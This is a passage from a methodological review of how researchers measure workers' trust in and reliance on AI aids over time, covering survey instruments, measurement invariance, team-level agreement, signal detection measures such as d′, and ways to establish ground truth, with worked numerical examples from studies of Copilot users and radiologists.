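There is less evidence about other office work. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) reports on an eight-week trial at the North Carolina Department of Transportation in 2025. Employees used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel, to draft documents, summarise emails and take meeting notes. They completed a survey before they received training or access, and another in the last week of the trial.

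All 175 participants answered the first survey and 133 answered both. The researchers removed nine who had given the same answer to every question in at least one survey, which left 124. Average scores on a five-point scale changed as follows:

| Attitude | Before | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.85 | 3.62 |
| Ease of use | 3.60 | 3.69 |
| Intention to use | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.24 |

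Only the fall in usefulness was statistically significant. Employees seem to have found Copilot less helpful than they had expected without trusting it less. By the end, fewer were concerned about its accuracy and more were concerned about jobs and skills.

Average trust held steady, but individual employees' attitudes moved in both directions. Shoghli and colleagues sorted employees into three groups by their first answers on all four attitudes. Of the 35 "Skeptics", 40% later moved up to the middle group, and of the 19 "Champions", 68% moved to a less enthusiastic group. This looks like the convergence that some theories predict when optimists and sceptics learn from the same experience.

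But regression to the mean could produce much of this pattern, as with the colonoscopy centres that started with higher detection rates. The Champions began with an average trust score of 4.22, about one point above the average for everyone. If scores in the two surveys correlated at 0.6, we would expect the group to average about 3.8 the second time even if it had learned nothing about Copilot. A third survey would help, because a real change of opinion should persist, unlike a chance high score.

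Some of the trust questions were also about things that employees had little chance to observe. One was about Copilot's ability to handle sensitive data, but the department had told participants not to use it with confidential information. Another was about whether they could depend on it at critical moments, but the trial encouraged low-risk work. Answers to these questions could easily stay the same even as employees learned a lot about how well Copilot summarised their emails.

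The study had no comparison group and training continued throughout the eight weeks, so it can't separate the effects of use from those of training. Shoghli and colleagues conclude that the loss of 42 people before the second survey was largely random, because their starting scores were similar to everyone else's. But people who started with similar expectations may still have had different experiences, and those who found Copilot useless may have been less willing to answer another survey about it.

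The department also required staff to review everything Copilot produced, but attitude surveys can't show how carefully they did so. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults, provides slightly more direct evidence because it covers what people did with the output. Workers said they had used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and had substantially reworked or mostly redone only 5%.

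Workers reported these figures themselves, at a single point in time. If the same workers reported fewer edits a year later, they might be checking less carefully, or a newer model might be giving them less to correct. To tell which, researchers would need an independent judgement of the quality of the original outputs.

### Students and the general public

Larger surveys have followed people outside work, where they may not have to use AI and can stop if they dislike it. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues surveyed a sample of Americans six times, every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. In *From Creepiness to Delegation*, Ehrhardt reports that 1,007 people took part in the first survey and 434 in the last, a loss of 57%.

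Among other things, participants rated how useful and creepy they found their favourite AI based on a language model, how much they trusted it and how willing they were to let AI make decisions. Ehrhardt compares each person's answers with that person's own average over time, to test whether someone who finds the AI creepier than usual in one survey trusts it less in the next, and whether a change in trust comes before a change in willingness to delegate. This is better than comparing group averages, which would shift if the more enthusiastic participants stayed and the others left. But it can't hold the AI constant, because developers update their models and a participant's favourite may change.

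*Navigating the evolving landscape of human reliance on generative AI*, a summary by the podcast network WRKdefined, describes a study of the same design, with six surveys over ten months and more than 1,000 American participants. The summary doesn't name the researchers, but the study probably used the same panel. According to the summary, people became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. Willingness to delegate fell markedly for personal tasks but stayed fairly stable for professional writing.

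The summary interprets the decline as calibration, but people's willingness to delegate can't by itself show that they were too willing at first. The difference between personal and professional tasks suggests another explanation. Someone may believe that an AI would write a good letter to a grieving friend and still feel that they should write it themselves. Like the judges who were lenient towards young offenders, they could reject the aid without doubting its competence. The result is also second-hand and comes without figures for the size of the decline, so it is weak evidence about workers.

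Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, looked more directly at whether people can check AI's answers. They surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute three times in about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Some people dropped out and others joined, so at most 21 took part in all three surveys. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% (11 of 21) in the first survey to 96% (22 of 23) in the last.

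Participants also solved four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty and could use ChatGPT. Those who used it said whether they thought their answer was right and whether they could prove it. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right. Fewer people said they could prove their answer than believed it was right.

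That gap is large enough to take seriously as a warning, but it doesn't measure how checking changed with use. Only people who had used ChatGPT rated their confidence, so the comparison may be between their confidence and the accuracy of a wider group. The accuracy figures may not all describe the same people either. The first three, 95.2%, 81.0% and 66.7%, fit 21 answers but not 23, while the last, 47.8%, fits 23 but not 21. Hümmer and colleagues call the study a pilot and did no statistical tests.

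*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) suggests why people may keep using AI without becoming more enthusiastic about it. The study followed 114 people for over a year, outside any particular workplace. Their average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, or about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual changes, while both their positive and negative attitudes towards AI weakened. They may have come to see AI as an ordinary tool, which people can depend on heavily without having strong feelings about it.

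In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people who used chatbots every day. The researchers concluded that how people use AI depends partly on whether they feel it increases their agency, roughly their power to act and get things done. If so, someone may keep using a chatbot, or use it more, even if they trust its answers no more than at the start.

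## Measuring trust repeatedly

Usage logs record reliance rather than trust, so researchers also have to ask workers how much they trust an aid. A study that lasts for months has to ask the same workers many times. Earlier research offers few examples of this. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) examined the 128 most cited articles on the subject and found that 88 measured trust only once.

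### Questionnaires, single ratings and games

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive".

Jian and colleagues saw trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this with 1,485 Americans, who watched videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that either worked well or failed. Two separate scores fitted the answers better than one. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, compared with about −0.95 in the original study. Some of the separation may come from the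 wording, because people sometimes misread negative statements. But scoring the two separately takes no extra effort and can prevent a mistake.

Suppose a worker rates every trust statement 5 and every distrust statement 2, then discovers that the aid invents references. The worker raises the distrust ratings to 4 but leaves the trust ratings at 5, still trusting the aid to draft letters. Separate scores would show that distrust rose while trust stayed the same. A combined average would fall from 5.4 to 4.6 and look like a general loss of trust, when the worker may only have learned where the aid fails.

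Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, argue that older scales focus on whether a system works and cover too little of the social side of talking to a chatbot. They developed their own scale with almost 3,000 people in China and the United States. It covers competence, benevolence and integrity, emotional trust, and perceived risk. The competence questions are the most useful for studying calibration, because a belief about a chatbot's competence can be accurate or inaccurate in a way that warmth towards it can't. Warmth may still affect how long someone keeps using the chatbot.

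A single rating, such as the one drivers gave aloud in the swerving-car experiment, is much quicker. But one question can't separate trust from distrust, and there are no other answers to balance an accidentally high or low one. Scharowski and colleagues add that researchers often write their own question for a single study, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

Trust games come from economics. In the classic version, a player decides how much money to give a partner, the amount grows before the partner receives it, and the partner decides how much to return. In a version with an AI, the stake shows how much a person will risk on the AI. Staking money is a behaviour, so the amount depends on how much the person likes to gamble as well as on how much they trust the AI. A game also interrupts the working day and is not much like most jobs.

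### Which instruments register change

*Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods in an online experiment in which 228 people used a simulated AI for stock-market investments. Only the questionnaires detected changes in trust. The trust game could track changes in reliance, which fits the view that it measures behaviour.

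Single ratings can still register a sharp change, as they did when the car swerved and the drivers' ratings fell. But researchers who run a study for months are often looking for a slow drift, which random error can easily hide.

Subtracting a worker's January trust score from their June score removes much of what the two scores have in common but keeps the random error from both. How much this matters depends on the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90, a single rating has a reliability of 0.70, and workers' true levels of trust in January and June correlate at 0.7, then real differences in how workers changed account for 73% of the variation in the subtracted scores with the questionnaire, but only 41% with the single rating.

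Repeating the question can make up for this. The average of four single ratings from the same week would have a reliability of about 0.90 if trust was stable that week and the errors were independent. But repetition doesn't help if workers misunderstand the question in the same way every time.

### Keeping the burden low

Answering a long questionnaire every day would soon annoy people. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Jian scale's 12 statements interrupt what people are doing, so researchers typically save it for the end of a task.

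Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) report in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* that the fastest anyone completed a 21-statement questionnaire in their own trial runs was about three minutes, or nine seconds per statement. At that pace, completing the Jian scale 60 times would take a worker roughly an hour and three-quarters. Completing it once a day for 125 working days would take more than three and a half hours in total.

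McGrath and colleagues offer a short version with three of the 12 statements:

- "I am confident in the AI assistant."
- "The AI assistant is reliable."
- "I can trust the AI assistant."

They tested it in two experiments with 362 people, about half of whom received the short version and the rest the full one. Participants read a description of an assistant that performed well or badly, or that treated its user fairly or unfairly. Both versions distinguished the good assistants from the bad ones and predicted whether people intended to follow the assistant's recommendations. But nobody used a real assistant or answered more than once, so the experiments don't show whether the short version can detect gradual change. The short version also has no statements about distrust, so it could miss the worker who has become wary of invented references.

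A reasonable compromise is to ask the three short questions at the end of each day a worker uses the aid, and the full scale once a month. Weekly averages of the short answers would show roughly when trust began to change. The monthly scale would show whether distrust had changed too, and whether the short questions and the full scale still gave similar results. Over six months, this would take each worker about an hour, or roughly half that if the short questions were asked only twice a week.

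The wording should then stay the same. According to an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, more than half of publications alter the validated questionnaires they use, and few check whether the altered version still works. Researchers can reasonably replace "the system" with the name of the aid if they do so before the study starts. They should not ask about "today" in the daily survey if the monthly one asks about the aid in general, because after a bad day with a good aid, a worker could honestly answer 3 to the first and 6 to the second.

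### Why scores from different months may not be comparable

Even if the wording of a questionnaire stays the same, a rating of 5 in June may not mean what it meant in January. One of the seven trust statements in the Jian scale is "I am familiar with the system". Almost anyone who uses an aid for six months will become more familiar with it, whether or not they trust it more. If a worker's rating of that statement rises from 2 to 6 while the other six stay the same, the average trust score rises by 0.57 points. A researcher could easily mistake this for growing trust.

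Workers can also come to interpret the same statement differently. A new user might take "The AI assistant is reliable" to mean that it doesn't crash. Six months later, the same user might take it to mean that the assistant's answers are right. If the assistant never crashes but is often wrong, the user's rating will fall even though their opinion on both points has stayed the same.

Cui and colleagues found a possible sign of such changes. Related statements formed two groups in people's answers about products they had not used, and three in answers about products they had used. Experience may have taught users to make finer distinctions. But the two sets of answers came from different people and concerned different products, so the result doesn't show that anyone's understanding of the statements changed.

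Researchers can check for these problems by testing measurement invariance, which means that each statement relates to trust in the same way every time. The usual test assumes that

rating = baseline + weight × trust + error,

where each statement has its own baseline and weight. The baseline is the rating that people would tend to give at a fixed reference level of trust, and the weight is how much the rating rises as trust rises. The researchers fit this model to the answers from both months and add restrictions one at a time:

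1. The same statements belong together in both months. If they don't, workers may have begun to divide trust into different parts.
2. Each statement has the same weight in both months. If this holds, researchers can compare how trust relates to other things, such as workload.
3. Each statement also has the same baseline in both months. Only then can they compare average trust.

After each step, the researchers check whether the model fits the answers noticeably worse. The familiarity statement would probably fail the third step, because its baseline rises with use. They could then leave that statement out of the comparison, or let its baseline vary and estimate the change in trust from the other statements. Sun and colleagues say that developers of trust scales don't consistently run this kind of test.

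Many workplace studies are too small to fit the two-score model of the Jian scale. Scharowski and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of 20 responses for each quantity that a model estimates. This model has at least 25 such quantities, so it would need about 500 people. Researchers studying 40 radiologists could instead plot the ratings for each statement separately and ask a few of the radiologists, early and late in the study, what they had in mind when they answered. If the ratings for one statement change and the others don't, the average is probably misleading.

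The test also can't detect a change that affects all statements equally, because it looks for statements whose ratings change differently from the others. Suppose a programmer rates the office aid 6 on every statement in January, then tries a much better one at home. In June, the programmer might rate the office aid 4 on every statement, though it works as well as before and the programmer expects just as many mistakes from it. The programmer's standard for a high rating has changed, but the test would miss this because every rating fell by two points.

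One way to detect a change in workers' standards is to have them also rate the same description of an imaginary aid each time, for example one that is right in 18 of 20 cases and gives no warning when it is unsure. If the ratings of the imaginary aid and the real one fall by the same amount, a change of standard is the more likely explanation. This assumes that workers judge both aids by the same standard, which they may not.

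Bored workers may repeat their earlier answers, which can hide real changes in trust. If trust falls by half a point but 30% of workers repeat last month's answers, the measured average falls by only 0.35. Researchers can look for people who give the same answer to every statement, as those running the Copilot trial did, or who finish implausibly fast. They should be slower to remove someone who gives high ratings for both trust and distrust. That person may be careless, or may trust the aid with some tasks and distrust it with others, which could be sensible.

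Asking about trust might also change it. A worker who is asked every evening whether an AI tool is reliable may start to notice more of its mistakes. Schrills, Franke and colleagues looked for this effect in *Questioning trust in AI research* (2026), a study of 149 people who judged patterns in abstract figures with advice from an AI. Participants filled in a long or short trust questionnaire, some before the first block of trials and others before the second. Neither the timing nor the length had a detectable effect on how people used the advice.

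That is reassuring about a single questionnaire, although a simple comparison of two groups of about 75 could easily miss a difference smaller than half a standard deviation. It is weaker evidence about 125 daily surveys. A long study could test the effect of daily surveys by randomly assigning some workers to receive only the monthly questionnaire, then comparing how often the two groups override the aid.

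### Stated trust and behaviour

Even a good trust score may be a poor predictor of what a person will do. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 298 of the 300 people recruited online. Participants imagined that they worked in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. An AI gave advice, which was right for 11 students and wrong for four. About half the participants saw the advice immediately, and the rest had to give their own answer first. Everyone completed a trust questionnaire at the end.

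Stated trust correlated at only 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI, so it explained about 6% of the variation in agreement. Schrills and colleagues also found very low correlations between trust and behaviour. Spillner and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure both trust and reliance.

The advice is sound, but the low correlation may understate how closely the two are related. With only 15 cases, chance strongly affects each participant's agreement rate. If every participant had the same 73% chance of agreeing in each case, their rates would still have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, close to the actual 12.5. Much of the difference between participants may therefore have been chance, which no questionnaire could predict. A study that recorded hundreds of decisions per worker might find a stronger relationship.

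The other main result was that people who decided before seeing the advice over-relied on it more often. The accuracy and agreement rates imply that, overall, participants accepted about 82% of the right advice and half of the wrong advice. The estimated effect of deciding first is roughly equivalent to accepting 56% of the wrong advice instead of 44%. Average stated trust did not differ reliably between the two procedures, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in over-reliance.

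Spillner and colleagues had reason to expect that deciding first would reduce overreliance. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which it did so more than explanations did. Anchoring to a first answer should also protect people from bad advice. The increase they found instead may be specific to this task, since the stakes were imaginary and all the wrong advice concerned the same four students.

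Still, because the results conflict, researchers can't predict whether recording a first answer will raise or lower reliance. If they introduce this step halfway through a long study, they can't separate its effect from that of experience.

### Asking workers whether their trust is well calibrated

Researchers can also ask workers directly whether they trust an aid the right amount. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) did this in a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea. Each person chose an AI system they had used, then rated statements about whether their trust matched its performance and whether they could judge when to trust it.

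People who trusted their system more also thought their trust was better calibrated, with a correlation of 0.63. But Rehman did not measure how well any of the systems performed. He acknowledges that people who trust a system may feel confident in that trust even when it is excessive.

The question has a deeper problem. Anyone who believed that they trusted an aid too much would already have begun to trust it less. Most people will therefore say that their trust is about right, whatever it is. Take three workers who use an aid that is right in 80 cases out of 100:

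| Worker | Right answers expected per 100 | "Does your trust match the aid's performance?" | Error in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | Yes | 15 too high |
| B | 80 | Yes | None |
| C | 60 | Yes | 20 too low |

All three answer honestly, but only B is right. To judge their own calibration, A and C would need to know how accurate the aid is, and if they knew that, they would correct their expectations.

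The second column is much more useful. Researchers can ask, "Of the next 100 suggestions, how many do you expect to be right?" and compare the answer with the number that are actually right. They can ask separately about easy and difficult cases to find out whether a worker knows where the aid tends to fail. This estimate is also less affected by changes in the worker's personal standards than a rating of "reliable" is. It still doesn't show whether the worker can spot an individual wrong answer, so researchers need measures of behaviour to test that.

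### Trust in a team

Many workers share an aid with colleagues, and a manager may want to know how much a whole team trusts it. The obvious method is to average the members' scores, but an average can describe a team in which nobody holds the average view. Imagine two teams of five, both with an average trust of 4 out of 7:

| Team | Individual scores | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
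| South | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 4 | 6.5 |

"Moderate trust in the aid" is a reasonable description of North. South has two sceptics, two enthusiasts and one person in between, so training designed for moderate trust would suit almost no one in South.

A common index of agreement within a team compares the variance of its scores with the variance that random answers would produce:

agreement = 1 − (variance of the team's scores / variance of random answers).

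If people picked each number from 1 to 7 equally often, the variance would be 4. North therefore scores 0.88. South's result is below zero, which researchers usually count as no agreement. They often require at least 0.7 before averaging a group's answers, though this threshold is only a convention.

The index can overstate agreement because people rarely use the whole scale. Suppose everyone in a company answers 4, 5 or 6 about equally often, regardless of their team. The variance would be about 0.67, and a typical team would score 0.83 even if its members had never discussed the aid. Researchers should also check whether members of the same team resemble each other more than they resemble people in other teams. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the total variation in scores that lies between teams. If it is close to zero, high agreement within a team is not evidence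 of a view particular to that team.

Even when teams differ, a small team's average is imprecise. If 20% of the variation in scores lies between teams, the average has a reliability of about 0.56 for a team of five and 0.83 for a team of 20. Small teams will appear to gain and lose trust from month to month partly by chance, and a single new member can shift the average without anyone changing their mind.

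The wording of the question also matters. Workers who rate the statement "I can trust the AI assistant" give their own opinion, while those who rate "My team trusts the AI assistant" describe their team's. The second wording is better for studying a team's shared attitude, but a new member may not know what the team thinks, and a sceptic may report the majority view. A study should choose one wording and use it each time it measures trust.

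Researchers should also report the spread of scores each month. A team whose scores are all 4 in January and are 2, 2, 4, 6 and 6 in June has the same average both times, but its members now disagree about how much to trust the aid. How much that matters depends on who makes the decisions. Everyone's trust affects the result if the team votes on each case, but if one radiologist signs each report, that radiologist's trust matters far more than the department's average.

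## Measuring whether reliance was right

To tell whether workers follow an AI's advice in the right cases, researchers need a record of each case and good evidence of the correct answer.

### What to record in each case

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The aid's output as the worker saw it, with the software version | Separating a change in the workers from a change in the aid |
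| The worker's own judgement before seeing the output, where possible | Finding out whether the aid changed the worker's mind |
| The final decision, including any partial change | Counting overrides and partial agreement |
| What the worker did to check the output | Telling a considered acceptance from an automatic one |
| The right answer, with its source and date | Judging whether the decision was correct |

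Researchers should save the AI's output when the worker sees it. If the AI's maker later reruns old cases through new software, the database may contain an answer that the worker never saw. Researchers should also record the cases in which the AI gave no alert, or the data will leave out every danger that the AI missed.

The signs that someone has checked an AI's output depend on the job. A radiologist may open an earlier scan, a programmer may run tests, and an office worker may open the document behind a summary. The time between output and decision is easy to record but hard to interpret, since a long pause could be careful reading or a phone call. Researchers also have to decide which version of the work counts as final. Programmers often delete code they have accepted, so a study of coding tools might compare the AI's output with what remains a week later.

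### Following right and wrong advice

With these records, researchers can calculate two rates:

rate of following right advice = right outputs followed / all right outputs

rate of following wrong advice = wrong outputs followed / all wrong outputs.

The first should be high and the second low. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combine them using signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes. The measure of ability is d′ ("d-prime"), and the measure of readiness is c:

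d′ = z(rate for right advice) − z(rate for wrong advice)

c = −½ × [z(rate for right advice) + z(rate for wrong advice)].

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A worker who follows 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 2. A worker who follows right and wrong advice at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is. The value of c is negative for workers who tend to accept advice and positive for those who tend to reject it.

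An invented example shows why these measures are worth the trouble. An aid gives a worker 1,000 alerts a year, of which 860 are true. The worker rejects 30% of them in the first year and 12% in the second, much like the radiologists in the embolism study. The fall could come from learning or from deference:

| | Year one | Year two, learning | Year two, deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts rejected | 190 | 10 | 76 |
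| False alerts rejected | 110 | 110 | 44 |
| False alerts accepted | 30 | 30 | 96 |
| Agreement with the aid | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| Correct decisions | 780 | 960 | 828 |
| Right advice followed | 78% | 99% | 91% |
| Wrong advice followed | 21% | 21% | 69% |
| d′ | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

The agreement rate is the same in both versions of the second year, and accuracy rises in both. A manager who saw correct decisions go from 780 to 828 would probably be pleased. But the worker now accepts more than three times as many false alerts, a problem that shows up as a fall in d′.

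Whether the deferring worker has become worse at the job depends on how bad each kind of error is. The worker now rejects 114 fewer true alerts than in year one and accepts 66 more false ones. This change does net harm only if accepting a false alert is at least 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a true one. If the two errors were equally bad, the worker would do better still by accepting every alert, which would give 860 correct decisions.

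A lower d′ also doesn't prove that the worker has lost any skill. Under deference, the worker rejects both true and false alerts 40% as often as before. Someone who accepted 60% of alerts without looking, and examined the rest as well as ever, would produce the same figures. Records of which alerts the worker examined would help to distinguish this person from someone who examines every alert but has become worse at judging them.

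Accepting more false alerts doesn't prove a loss of discrimination either. Suppose the worker's d′ stayed at 1.6 and only their readiness to accept alerts increased. To reach the same 12% rejection rate, they would reject about 50 true alerts and 70 false ones. They would accept 70 false alerts, up from 30, but make about 880 correct decisions.

Researchers can't calculate d′ directly if a worker follows all the right advice or none of the wrong advice, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, solves this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0% with 0.5/n and 100% with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is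 the number of cases.

These corrections matter most when there are few cases. For a worker who follows all eight right outputs in a month and rejects both wrong ones, adding to every count gives a d′ of 2.6, while changing only the extreme rates gives 2.2. A worker with the same perfect record over 80 right outputs and 20 wrong ones would score about 4.5 by either method. A researcher comparing a quiet month with a busy one could therefore mistake a larger number of cases for better judgement. Reporting the raw counts beside d′ lets readers check for this.

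Researchers should also calculate the measures separately for cases with and without an alert. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person who makes the best use of an alarm should need less evidence of danger after an alert than without one. Pooling the cases mixes these two standards, so the result can change just because alerts become more common.

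### Finding out what was true

The example assumes that someone knows which alerts were false. At work, the obvious way to find out is to wait for the outcome, but that can take longer than the study. One of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed records whether people released from custody were arrested again within three years. By the time such outcomes are known, the aid may have gone through several versions.

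Outcomes may also be available only for some decisions. A hospital that does a biopsy only when a doctor accepts an alert will never learn which rejected alerts were true. Another hospital might review only the overrides, because they look like possible mistakes. In the 1,000-alert example, each hospital would miss one of the two changes:

| | Year one | Year two, learning | Year two, deference |
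|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted alerts that were false | 4% | 3% | 11% |
| Rejected alerts that were false | 37% | 92% | 37% |

The hospital that follows up accepted alerts would detect the deference but little of the learning. The hospital that reviews overrides would detect only the learning, because deference leaves each rejection as likely to be right as before.

Researchers can fix this by verifying random samples of both accepted and rejected alerts. In year one, for example, they might check 70 of the 700 accepted alerts and 150 of the 300 rejected ones. Each accepted alert they checked would then stand for ten alerts, and each rejected one for two.

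An expert panel can provide answers sooner and for any case the researchers choose, but experts who see the aid's output may be swayed by it. Suppose a panel wrongly confirms 40 of the 140 false alerts, independently of what the worker decided. It would overrate the deferring worker, who more often makes the same error, with about 843 correct decisions instead of 828, and underrate the learning worker, with about 937 instead of 960.

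The experts should therefore not see the aid's output or the worker's decision, and they should judge cases both with and without alerts. It also helps if they don't use the aid in their own work, since long use may have changed what they look for.

An aid can influence ground truth in less obvious ways. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 1,500 prostate MRI cases, of which only 1,001 had a biopsy result. Experts had outlined the tumour in 220 of the 425 cases labelled as cancer, and an AI had outlined it in the rest. Chen and colleagues tested radiologists only on cases with a biopsy result. This gave them much better evidence of the right answer, but patients who have a biopsy are usually those whose doctors already suspected cancer, so these cases may be harder than the ones radiologists normally see.

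Researchers don't have to wait to learn the right answers if they plant cases where they already know them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate. They chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong about eight, when a random selection would have included about two errors.

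Planting errors works well in a single session but could spoil a study that lasts for months, because workers learn from the errors they notice. If an aid is right in 45 of a worker's 50 cases each week, adding five extra cases with planted errors would cut the reliability the worker experiences from 90% to 82%. Any fall in trust might then be a reasonable response to the study.

The kind of error researchers plant also matters. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they can't. A test that uses only random errors wouldn't show whether a worker has learned where an aid tends to fail. Real past errors by the same aid make a fairer test.

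The ethical limits are strictest where a wrong decision could hurt someone. Researchers shouldn't give a doctor false advice about a patient who is waiting for treatment, unless they can reliably step in before the doctor acts on it. Using old cases in a separate test session is safer, though workers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. If researchers plant test cases in ordinary work, workers should agree beforehand to occasional tests without knowing which cases are planted. Workers also need a guarantee that their managers won't see individual results, or they may start checking to protect their jobs.

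### What the worker would have decided alone

To find out whether the advice changed a decision, Schemmer and colleagues ask for a judgement before the advice appears, then count only the cases in which the worker and the aid disagree:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the worker was wrong and the aid was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the worker was right and the aid was wrong.

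The prostate MRI study makes it possible to calculate both for professionals. Eight radiologists each read 75 scans. For every scan they recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. The 600 readings divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis matched the AI's | 307 | 112 |
| First diagnosis differed, radiologist switched | 29 | 8 |
| First diagnosis differed, radiologist kept it | 80 | 64 |

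Relative AI reliance was 29 out of 109, or 27%. Relative self-reliance was 64 out of 72, or 89%. The radiologists rarely changed their minds, although the AI was right in 60% of the disagreements. Their accuracy rose from 63% alone to 66% with the AI, but accepting all the AI's answers would have raised it to 69%.

The radiologists' final answer matched a wrong AI output in 120 readings, all of which would count as overreliance in the four-outcome table. The radiologist had already made the same error alone in 112 of them, and switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in only eight. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the broader count and ten used Schemmer's narrower one.

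Schemmer's measures leave out the 112 shared errors because nobody can tell whether the AI influenced them. But a radiologist who was unsure of a wrong diagnosis might have looked again if the AI had not confirmed it. A study should therefore report the number of shared errors, even though it can't classify them.

The choice of denominator can also make the same behaviour look very different. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides the number of switches to the aid's answer by the number of disagreements, which gives 20% for these radiologists. Dividing by all decisions gives 6%. There can also be few disagreements to measure. One radiologist had only three cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, so a single decision could move their relative self-reliance by 33 percentage points.

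High relative self-reliance can be a sign of good judgement or of stubbornness. To tell which, researchers should compare how often people switched to right advice with how often they switched to wrong advice:

| Study | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ in disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, radiologists | 27% | 11% | 0.6 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, advice only | 30% | 28% | 0.0 |
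| Schemmer and colleagues, with explanations | 39% | 31% | 0.2 |
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets combined | 34% | 20% | 0.4 |

The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from average rates. They cannot be compared with those in the 1,000-alert example, which includes cases where the worker would have agreed with the aid anyway.

In Schemmer's group without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, but participants rejected right advice almost as often as wrong advice. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but someone who kept their own answer in a random 71% of disagreements would have done about as well. The explanations may have helped a little, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.05 for the rise in switching to right advice).

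Berger and colleagues also found, across more than 41,000 decisions about medical images, fake videos, news headlines and other material, that people were reluctant to change their minds and not very good at choosing when to do so. The AI was right 77% of the time across these datasets, so this reluctance usually made their decisions less accurate.

### The cost of asking first

Recording a first judgement takes time. In the prostate study, the median reading took 145 seconds, including the first diagnosis and any revision. In a second session at least a month later, the radiologists saw the AI's answer immediately and took 116 seconds. The 29-second difference would add about 19 minutes to a day of 40 scans. This may overstate the extra time, because by the second session the radiologists had already read the 50 scans used in the comparison.

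Asking people to decide first can also change their final decisions, although the direction of the effect differed across the experiments described earlier. Chen and colleagues found that radiologists' final agreement with the AI was 75.5% when they decided first and 78.4% in a second session, when they saw the AI's answer immediately. But the second session also began with a summary of each radiologist's performance and the AI's, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The sets of scans also differed, and the AI was right about 69% of those in the first session and 76% in the second. On the 50 scans used in both sessions, accuracy was almost the same.

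Over several months, workers may also put less effort into a first answer they know they can revise. Their unaided skill would then seem to decline even if they could still do the job well without the aid.

One compromise is to ask workers for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases. This takes less time than asking in every case, and comparing final decisions in those cases with the rest would show whether asking affects what workers decide. The sample must include enough disagreements between workers and the aid to be useful. If they disagree in 10% of cases, a worker who handles 1,000 cases a year will provide only about ten sampled disagreements.

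Researchers can also do without first judgements if they have a comparable group working without the aid. Berger and colleagues' model assumes that people don't change their minds when the AI agrees with them. In yes-or-no tasks, it follows that

relative AI reliance = (aided accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (1 − unaided accuracy), in cases where the aid is right

relative self-reliance = aided accuracy / unaided accuracy, in cases where the aid is wrong.

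The prostate study lets us check this method. If the first diagnoses had come from a separate group of equally skilled radiologists, the formulas would have given 24% and 89%, close to the actual 27% and 89%. The gap comes from three readings in which a radiologist abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI had confirmed.

The method is riskier in a long study, because the two groups may not stay equally skilled. If the workers with the aid lose some of their unaided skill, the formulas will count errors they would now make even without the aid as errors of reliance. Testing both groups occasionally without the aid would help detect this.

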